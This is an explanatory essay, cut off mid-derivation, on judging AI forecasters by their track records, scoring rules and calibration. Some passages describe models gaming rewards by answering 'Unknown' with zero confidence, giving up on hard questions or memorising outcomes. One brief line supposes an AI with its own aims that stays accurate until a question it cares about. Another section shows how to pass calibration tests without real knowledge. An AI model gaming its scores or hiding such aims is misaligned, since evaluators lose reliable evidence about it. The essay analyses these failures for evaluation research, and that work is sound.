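# Trusting AI predictions on the strength of a track record

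## What a forecasting record is and why it might justify trust

A forecast is a probability that a person or machine gives to a stated event before the outcome is known. A single forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may have been mistaken, or this may have been one of the three days in ten when a correct 70% forecast is followed by dry weather. A track record is easier to judge because it lists many of a forecaster's past forecasts with their outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such records from political and economic experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that these experts did barely better than chance, though Tetlock later found a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. AI systems are now also building track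 records, and the best of them equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 forecasts that have since resolved, meaning that events have settled them under rules fixed in advance. Events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and its other probabilities were about as accurate. A health service now asks it about a new treatment, and it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous side effect. How much should its record increase anyone's confidence in that estimate?

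Without the AI, a person could start from the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among cases of the same kind. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Nineteen were later withdrawn for safety reasons, 17 of them within ten years of approval. So if someone knows only that a drug is new, the chance of a safety withdrawal within ten years is about 3.2%, or slightly higher, because the newest drugs in the count had not yet had their full ten years. The AI's figure is about thirty times lower. It may have good grounds, such as the treatment's resemblance to compounds with decades of safe use. But if the health service could check those grounds itself, it would hardly need to ask the AI, so its trust in the figure has to rest mainly on the AI's track record.

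The difference can determine whether the treatment is worth offering. Suppose the health service counts a disaster as 500 times as bad as the treatment is good. Then the treatment is worth offering if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. A 0.1% chance is low enough, but at 3.2% the expected harm is sixteen times the benefit.

The example is invented, and nobody in medicine seems to have a record like it. According to *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of AI forecasts about late-stage cancer trials, no known study of trial outcomes had reported either the usual score for probability forecasts or a plot of predicted probabilities against actual outcomes. The thousand old forecasts in the example would probably be mostly about subjects other than medicine.

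### What goes into a record

Here is a much smaller record, also invented. The AI made all ten forecasts on 1 January of the same year.

| Question | Forecast | Horizon | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator approve drug A by 30 June? | 80% | 4 months | Yes |
| Will trial B report results by 31 December? | 80% | 10 months | Yes |
| Will trial C enrol 500 patients by 30 June? | 80% | 5 months | Yes |
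| Will company D begin a new trial by 30 September? | 80% | 9 months | No |
| Will hospital group E adopt drug A by 31 December? | 80% | 11 months | Yes |
| Will drug F get a new safety warning by 31 December? | 20% | 12 months | No |
| Will the price of drug G fall by 30 June? | 20% | 6 months | No |
| Will trial H stop early, before 30 September? | 20% | 2 months | Yes |
| Will a rival to drug A win approval by 31 December? | 20% | 12 months | No |
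| Will the regulator recall drug J by 31 March? | 20% | 3 months | No |

Of the five events at 80%, four happened. Of the five at 20%, one did. This agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies is calibration. In symbols, a forecaster has it if, for every probability $p$ that it gives,

$$P(\text{event happens} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p.$$

Ten forecasts could match this well by luck, but over a long run calibration is valuable. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) explains that a decision maker can act on calibrated forecasts as if they were correct, at least on average. The "on average" matters for the treatment, because calibration at 80% describes all the occasions on which the forecaster gives 80%, taken together. The four events that happened could have been near-certainties, and the one that failed a long shot. Likewise, a forecaster could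 be perfectly calibrated at 0.1% over a thousand assorted questions and still be badly wrong about one drug.

A hit rate means little because it depends on how hard the questions were, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, and anyone can score 100% on whether the sun will rise. If every forecast above 50% counts as a yes, the forecasts in the table were right eight times out of ten. Half of the events happened, so the base rate is 50% and that score is at least better than flipping a coin. With a base rate of 3.2%, a forecaster who answered "no withdrawal" for every new drug would be right about 97% of the time but would be no help to the health service.

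The horizon is the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question. A question can resolve yes early, as when trial H stopped in its second month, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline. The treatment has a ten-year window, so bad news could arrive in any month, but good news can't be confirmed until the window ends. The median time from approval to withdrawal among the 22 drugs that Lexchin studied was 1,271 days (about three and a half years), though synthetic salmon calcitonin took over 21 years.

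Everything in the table also depends on the resolution rule, and "a disastrous side effect" is too vague to serve as one. A rule could count withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind the US drug regulator, the FDA, puts on a label), or any safety action. The base rates for these differ widely. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs, of which 2 (3.8%) left the market for safety reasons, 6 (11.5%) received a new boxed warning, and 36 (69%) had some safety action. A forecast of 0.1% would therefore mean something very different under each rule.

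Real questions have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, partly because the country does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted an ambiguity in the wording. Organisers sometimes give up on a question and annul it. An honest record includes annulled questions, as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does by listing them beside the resolved ones.

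### Why ask an AI for predictions

An AI that only predicts leaves decisions with people, who can check its predictions by running an experiment or waiting, whereas an AI that acts makes its mistakes directly in the world. This is a large part of the appeal of designs such as Scientist AI, which Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe as a predictor kept separate from whatever acts. Checking predictions against events also gets around a weakness that Harford sees in both human experts and language models, a talent for plausible self-justification. An AI can easily produce a fluent explanation of why a treatment is safe, but giving a probability leaves it open to correction by the results.

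A proof would be better still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a verifier check an AI's output against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government programme with related aims has since narrowed its focus to tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

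Nobody can write such a proof for the new treatment today. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. People can still ask for probabilities and score them against what happens. The resulting record is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the cases that came up, while a proof covers every case within its world model (though the model may be wrong). Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. That suggests a low failure rate on the same kind of roads, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

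Weaker evidence can still be good evidence, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why a layperson may rely on it. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) uses the example of a statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If the same forecaster keeps getting such statements right in advance, a layperson can infer that the forecaster has information and a method that other people lack, without knowing what the method is. The argument applies well to AI systems, because people can score a system's predictions without understanding how it reached them.

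Goldman's argument is somewhat weaker for forecasters. His most convincing cases have a vast number of possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. A guesser has a fair chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, so each success is weaker evidence and a forecaster needs many of them. Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute for a long record. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that she reached her view independently of the first. On the question about colds, a rival AI from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. But according to Astral Codex Ten, such forecasters are usually general models like ChatGPT or Claude with extra software around them, so two of them may well make the same errors, and nobody can check these two forecasts before 2040.

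### From "accurate so far" to "believe it here"

Goldman's layperson trusts an expert on the next question in a subject because of the expert's past success in that subject. The health service can trust the AI's 0.1% figure on the basis of its thousand forecasts only if all of the following are true.

1. The score rewards honesty. The AI does best, on average, by reporting the probability it actually arrives at, and gains nothing by shading it up or down.
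2. The record is clean, in that the AI made its forecasts without access to the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call it the gold standard to ask about events still to come, wait, and then score the answers. Many studies use past events instead, where the answers can leak in.
3. The record is long enough that luck does not explain it, and this has to hold among forecasts near 0.1% as well as overall.
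4. Nobody picked the questions to flatter the AI, and the AI did not do so itself.
5. The new question resembles the old ones. Forecasters with good calibration on short, precise questions may lack it on long-term, vague ones, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns.
6. The outcome will arrive in time to correct errors. If a million patients take the treatment in its first year and the harm shows up in the fourth, the correction comes too late for them.
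7. The forecast does not change the outcome, and the AI behaves as it did while it was earning its record. Doctors who hear "0.1%" might stop looking for side effects, for example, and an AI with aims of its own might be accurate until a question came along that it cared about.

People do reject one of these steps, sometimes for reasons that are hard to distinguish from wishful thinking. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and thinks highly of AI forecasters, asked two of them how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was. His own movement was putting its money and energy into that cause. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He stayed hopeful because he thought the question was probably outside the range where such forecasters are good, and he admitted that this was "a bad look". He may be right about the range, but his claim would be easier to believe if he had set its limits before he saw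 the forecasts.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how firm the chain has to be. Suppose the health service is 99% sure of each premise and treats them as independent. Then it should be about 93% sure of all seven ($0.99^7 \approx 0.93$). If it falls back on the base rate whenever the chain breaks, its own probability of disaster is

$$0.93 \times 0.1\% + 0.07 \times 3.2\% \approx 0.3\%,$$

three times the AI's figure and above the 0.2% at which the treatment stops being worth offering. At 95% for each premise the result is about 1%. To stay under 0.2% the health service would have to be about 97% sure of the whole chain, which means about 99.5% sure of each premise.

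The assumptions are crude. The premises are not really independent, and an AI that fails on one of them may still predict far better than the base rate. But the conclusion that this kind of doubt affects small probabilities most seems robust. If the AI had given a 60% probability to something with a base rate of 50%, the same 7% of doubt would have moved the answer by less than one percentage point. With the treatment, more than two thirds of the final 0.3% comes from the chance that the record is misleading, and the rest from the risk that the AI reported.

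## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

To trust the 0.1% figure, the health service must first assume that the AI does best by reporting the probability it actually arrives at. Whether it does depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a score. Some natural formulas give a forecaster a reason to report a probability it does not believe.

The simplest formula charges the forecaster the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% loses 0.3 with probability 0.7, and 0.7 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.42. By reporting 100% instead, the same forecaster would lose only 0.3 on average. In general, if the event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected loss is

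$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p = q+(1-2q)p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. For anything less likely than not, the best report is 0%. The AI's best report for the treatment is therefore 0%, and it would still be 0% if the AI believed the probability was 3.2% or 40%.

Accuracy, or the hit rate, is a little better because it doesn't penalize an honest probability, but it doesn't reward one either. A forecaster who believes 70% gets the same score for reporting 51%, 70% or 99%, since all three count as a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that several studies of AI forecasters report accuracy, but would keep it only as a sanity check.

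A rule that rewards honesty has to do better than this for every possible belief. Let $S(p,y)$ be the penalty for a forecast $p$ when the outcome is $y$. The rule is proper if, for every $q$ and every $p$,

$$q\,S(q,1)+(1-q)\,S(q,0)\;\le\;q\,S(p,1)+(1-q)\,S(p,0),$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p=q$. The left side is what an honest forecaster expects to lose, and the right side is the expected loss from reporting $p$. By this definition the linear rule is improper, while accuracy is proper but not strictly so.

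### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared distance, $(p-y)^2$. Squaring is enough to repair the linear rule, as the expected loss shows:

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q-2pq+p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

A forecaster who believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$ expects a Brier score of $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, where lower is better. Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when $p=q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.22 by reporting 80% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

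The log score charges $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The expected loss again splits in two:

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p) \;=\; \underbrace{-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}}.$$

The entropy does not depend on the reported probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is the extra expected loss from reporting $p$ when the probability is $q$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the only minimum is at the honest report, $p=q$.

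In both derivations, $q$ can stand for the forecaster's belief or for the true chance of the event. If $q$ is the belief, the result is that a forecaster expects to score best by reporting honestly. If $q$ is the true chance, the result implies that a forecaster with better beliefs will tend to score better over a long record. A poor score could come from an honest forecaster with bad information or from a well-informed one that misreports its beliefs, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

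Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 article by Glenn Brier in *Monthly Weather Review* and the log score to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952). Weather forecasters needed a way to check probabilities of rain, but the same mathematics applies to any stated probability. Leonard Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971) is about getting people to state their probabilities, and Paleka and colleagues cite it for the point that scoring by accuracy gives no incentive to state them honestly. The standard modern reference is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007). By then the theory covered a family of proper rules, of which Brier's and Good's are the best known.

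### Why calibration is not enough

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability $p_k$ into one group. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in the group, $\bar y_k$ the fraction of its events that happened, and $\bar y$ the base rate over all $N$ forecasts. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

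Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and it is subtracted because it lowers the loss. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

The ten medical forecasts tabulated earlier make an easy example because the events happened at exactly the stated rates of 80% and 20%. Here is that record next to those of three other forecasters on the same ten questions. Two of them sorted the events into the same two groups but gave different probabilities, and the third gave every event 50%.

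| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster, which gives probabilities of 95% and 5%, easily beats the constant forecast even though it is wrong four times as often as those probabilities imply. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives this as a reason to measure calibration separately, because anyone who weighs a probability against costs, as the health service does, needs that probability to be right.

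But the forecaster who gave 50% to everything has no calibration error at all. A forecaster that knows the base rate can be perfectly calibrated by stating that rate every time, whatever the question. A common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, has the same weakness. It is calculated by sorting forecasts into bins (usually ten), finding the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of events in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports this number but never uses it to decide between methods, since a constant forecast at the base rate can bring it to zero. A forecaster can even pass some calibration tests without knowing the base rate, as the next section explains.

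The uncertainty term matters when reading published scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models, without news search, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after their training data ended, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but the questions were unbalanced, and always forecasting their base rate would have scored 0.216. At least half of the models' apparent advantage over the 50% forecast therefore came from the mix of questions. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, which is better than the 50% forecast but worse than the base-rate forecast.

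Calibration can also favour the less useful of two forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than 10%, and none of the others do. The second forecast is still more useful to someone who wants to know the next pope, because it gives him a 10% chance rather than 1%.

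Proper scores also rank the forecaster who picks front-runners above the one who gives everyone 1%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0085 and 0.0099. In Murphy's decomposition, picking front-runners adds about 0.0005 of calibration error but gains 0.0019 of discrimination. The difference is larger under the log score, at 0.032 nats against 0.056.

Part of the penalty in this example comes from having only one conclave. At most one of the five front-runners can become pope, so the events given a 10% chance must happen either 0% or 20% of the time, and even an ideal forecaster would look miscalibrated. Over many conclaves, the frequency could settle at 10%. Both forecasters would then be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test could not tell them apart.

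### Small probabilities

The Brier and log scores both reward honesty, but their penalties for misreporting the probability of a rare event differ greatly. The table gives the expected extra loss from a wrong forecast, calculated from the formulas above.

| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.00096 | 0.080 |
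| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |

Under the log score, forecasting 0.1% for a 1% risk brings almost the same penalty as forecasting 59% for heads on a fair coin toss. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the coin toss error is a hundred times larger than for the understated risk. If the true risk of the treatment were the base rate of 3.2%, the AI's forecast of 0.1% would be too low by a factor of 32, and the health service would offer a treatment it should refuse. The Brier penalty for that error would be about the same as for forecasting 53% on a coin toss.

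One way to understand the difference is through the decisions that people make with forecasts. Picture many decision makers, each of whom takes precautions if the forecast is above some personal threshold $t$. A needless precaution costs $t$, and a missing one costs $1-t$. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above $p$ has failed to take precautions. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, their total cost is

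$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12(1-p)^2,$$

which is half the Brier score. (If the event does not happen, the same calculation gives $\tfrac12 p^2$.) So the Brier score treats every threshold as equally important. Only about 3% of these decision makers have thresholds between 0.1% and 3.2%, and nobody else would act differently on the two forecasts. The health service, with its threshold of 0.2%, happens to be among the 3%.

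Turtel and colleagues use this kind of construction to define other proper rules that give some parts of the scale more weight than others. Weighting each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$ produces the log score, so the log score gives far more importance to decisions that depend on very small or very large probabilities.

The Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently when a record mixes rare events with near coin tosses. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 1% and half have 50%. One forecaster understates every rare risk tenfold but is exactly right about the coin tosses. Another is exactly right about the rare risks but gives 51% to every coin toss. The first forecaster does slightly better on the Brier score, but on the log score its expected penalty for these errors is about 70 times the second's. Only the second forecaster is useful to the health service, because it gets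 the rare risks right.

Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but only gives the base rate on the 50% questions, gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who only gives the base rate for the rare events, but improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a lower, and so better, average of about 0.1. A benchmark that ranks forecasters by average Brier score will therefore favor skill on questions with probabilities near 50%. Scoring rare events separately, against their own base rate, and reporting the log score as well would correct this.

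Under the log score, a forecast of 0% for something that happens receives an infinite loss, so one such mistake ruins a record of any length. Designers often prevent this by cutting off the ends of the scale. In their experiments, Turtel and colleagues replaced any forecast below 0.1% with 0.1%, which limits the worst possible loss to 6.9 nats. But with that floor, a forecast of 0.001% scores the same as one of 0.1%. If the AI had trained on such a rule, its 0.1% for the treatment could be a considered estimate or just the lowest forecast the rule distinguishes.

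### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs above assume that the forecaster is trying to maximize its expected score. A contestant who wants a prize for first place may do better with reckless forecasts, as a later section explains. A language model that has never been trained on a scoring rule may not be trying to score well, in which case a proper rule measures its forecasts but gives it no incentive.

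The proofs also assume that every question counts toward the score. A forecaster that can skip questions without penalty can improve its average by leaving out the hard ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a simple defence, which is to give a missing forecast a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. An honest answer has an expected loss of $q(1-q)$, which is never more than 0.25, so skipping a question never improves the expected score. The paper used this rule mainly to keep training stable when a model's output contained no readable number. The proofs further assume that the forecast does not influence the outcome, which is discussed in the section on predictions that change events.

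Finally, the proofs assume that people record the outcomes correctly. Suppose they record a fraction $\eta$ of outcomes the wrong way round, whatever the question. An event with true probability $q$ then enters the record as a yes with probability

$$q' = \eta+(1-2\eta)q.$$

The forecaster's score depends on the recorded outcome, so its best report is now $q'$. With an error rate of 1%, the best report for a true probability of 0.1% is about 1.1%. Under the log score, the average penalty is 0.077 nats for the honest 0.1% and 0.060 for the inflated 1.1%. The average Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, for the same reason that other errors about small probabilities barely change the Brier score.

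Paleka and colleagues prove a related result about clamping, which means refusing to go below some probability $t$ or above $1-t$. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who clamps gets a better expected log score than one who always reports the truth, and the best clamp is

$$t^*=\frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}.$$

That is 2% when the error rate is 1%, and 9% when it is 5%. The average gain is small, under 0.005 nats even at a 5% error rate, because most questions in this model have probabilities well away from 0 and 1. The temptation would be stronger in a record of mostly rare events.

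Error rates like these occur in practice. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, then paid an expert forecaster to check 100 of them by hand. The expert found one "yes" that should have been "no", one "no" that should have been "yes", and two questions that the agents should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

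The formula probably overstates the danger for drug safety, since an agent is less likely to invent a drug withdrawal than to misjudge a vaguely worded news story. Even so, a record can test forecasts of 0.1% only if false yeses are much rarer than one in a thousand, and a sample of 100 checked answers is far too small to establish that.

### Training a model on a proper score

A proper score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. Developers who train models to reason usually reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. This reward again measures accuracy, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that we should expect it to produce an overconfident model.

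In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model from the Qwen family to answer factual questions that require several steps of reasoning, and to state its confidence in each answer. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. On new questions of the same kind, its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%).

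The results were weaker on six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia. The error was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. The proper score helped on these unfamiliar tasks, where training on correctness had increased the error. But an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still very large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

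The reward for correctness is essential because the model chooses the answer on which its confidence will be scored. Under the Brier score alone, it can answer "Unknown", state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with only the Brier score, and its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every set of questions. Training with only the log score had the same effect.

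Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the reward is large enough relative to the Brier term. Under the formula of Damani and colleagues, a calibrated model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects a reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This is never negative, so a real attempt never does worse on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence, which scores zero. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward becomes $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 50%, so the model does better to give up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues also saw this effect with the doubled term, as accuracy on the hardest questions in one set fell from 21% to under 10%. A forecaster answering someone else's questions cannot do this, because it does not choose which event its probability refers to.

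Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 real forecasting questions drawn from news stories, along with articles published before each forecast date. They tested it on another 965 similar questions. They repeated the training with five strictly proper scoring rules.

Using the log score as the reward cut expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043, and using the Brier score cut it to 0.057. Both lowered the average Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. Discrimination improved much less. Given a random event that happened and a random one that did not, the model's chance of assigning the higher probability to the event that happened rose from 72% to between 74% and 75%.

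A strictly proper rule that put most of its weight near 50% did worst, with a calibration error of 0.095, so strict propriety does not guarantee good results from training. The proof covers only the best possible report, and a model may be far from that report when training stops. The comparison used only one training run per rule, and a repeat with the log and Brier scores showed that small differences between the two can depend on the run.

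Models that train on outcomes for long enough may drift towards forecasts near 0% and 100%, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Each training question has only one recorded outcome, so a model that has met the question many times can score best by memorising that outcome. This would not contradict the proofs that proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, because those proofs are about averages over outcomes that the forecaster does not yet know.

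Of these experiments, the one closest to the health service's problem is in biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a hypothesis was true, given the results of related experiments. The hypotheses were about the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time. A much smaller open model, trained on proper scores, was better calibrated than both and better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

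Igoe and colleagues then trained a version on two of the fields and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, but its discrimination did not. Its probabilities still matched how often hypotheses were true, but it lacked the knowledge to give true hypotheses in the new field higher probabilities than false ones. Igoe and colleagues point out that exactly half the hypotheses in every field were true, so even the calibration may have been easy to carry over. A model that had learned only to stay near 50% would look calibrated in all three fields, but it would be badly wrong about a side effect with a base rate of 3.2%.

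## Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster, who has noticed the pattern, says 0% on dry days and 100% on rainy days, and is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a version of this example to argue that experts should be judged by their Brier scores and not by a calibration test alone. They add a forecaster who says 25% on dry days and 75% on rainy days. This forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.0625, than the one who always says 50%.

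The 50% forecaster at least knows how often it rains, but in the long run a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even that.

The case for testing calibration rests on a theorem that Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who updates them after each outcome, must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. If those probabilities are also the true ones, the forecaster will be well calibrated. Lasting miscalibration is therefore good evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

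Good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the events it predicts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated on every possible sequence of events, provided that it chooses some of its forecasts at random. Without this randomness, an opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecaster's rule could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. It would then always rain after a forecast of 30% and never after one of 80%, and every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. In a milder version by Oakes (1985), the opponent only sets the chance of rain to something other than the forecast. If the forecaster picks its forecast at random, the opponent can know the probability of each forecast but not which one will be picked,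 so this strategy no longer works.

Few people expected this result. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the original paper without review because they thought the result could not be true. The paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

### How the trick works

The simplest calibration test compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that a forecaster can pass it by repeating yesterday's weather, saying 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. After $T$ days the two averages differ by at most $1/T$. When rain falls every second day, this forecaster is wrong with complete certainty every day after the first. Its Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible, but it passes the test because its average forecast and the frequency of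 rain are both about 50%.

A proper calibration test would catch this, because it never rains on the days given 100%. Passing the proper test takes more bookkeeping. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a method that is simple enough to run by hand:

1. Use only a fixed grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each of these values, keep a running excess: the number of rainy days on which it was the forecast, minus the number it implied. If 60% was the forecast on 40 days and it rained on 26 of them, the excess is $26-24=+2$.
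3. If any value has an excess of exactly zero, forecast that value.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values such that the lower has a positive excess and the higher a negative one. There is always such a pair, because the excess at 0% cannot be negative and the excess at 100% cannot be positive.
5. Choose between the two at random, giving each a probability inversely proportional to the size of its excess.

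Here is an invented run that begins after 100 days. Values below 50% all have positive excesses and values above 70% all have negative ones, so only three columns matter.

| Day | Options (probability of choosing each) | Forecast | Weather | Excess at 50% | Excess at 60% | Excess at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | | | | +1.0 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| 101 | 60% (0.60) or 70% (0.40) | 60% | Rain | +1.0 | +2.4 | −3.0 |
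| 102 | 60% (0.56) or 70% (0.44) | 70% | Dry | +1.0 | +2.4 | −3.7 |
| 103 | 60% (0.61) or 70% (0.39) | 60% | Dry | +1.0 | +1.8 | −3.7 |
| 104 | 60% (0.67) or 70% (0.33) | 60% | Dry | +1.0 | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| 105 | 60% (0.76) or 70% (0.24) | 60% | Dry | +1.0 | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| 106 | 60% (0.86) or 70% (0.14) | 60% | Dry | +1.0 | 0.0 | −3.7 |
| 107 | 60% (its excess is zero) | 60% | Dry | +1.0 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
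| 108 | 50% (0.38) or 60% (0.62) | 50% | Dry | +0.5 | −0.6 | −3.7 |

By day 108 the forecasts have started to fall. The forecaster is only adjusting them to keep its overall record calibrated, though someone watching might conclude that it had noticed a dry spell and revised its view of the climate.

To see why the method works, write $G(c)$ for the excess at value $c$, and let $a$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. A forecast of $c$ changes $G(c)^2$ by $2G(c)(a-c)+(a-c)^2$. The last term is never more than 1, so the danger lies in the product $G(c)(a-c)$, which is positive when today's error adds to the old ones. The method chooses $c_1$ with probability $p_1$ and $c_2$ with probability $p_2$ so that $p_1G(c_1)+p_2G(c_2)=0$. The expected product is then

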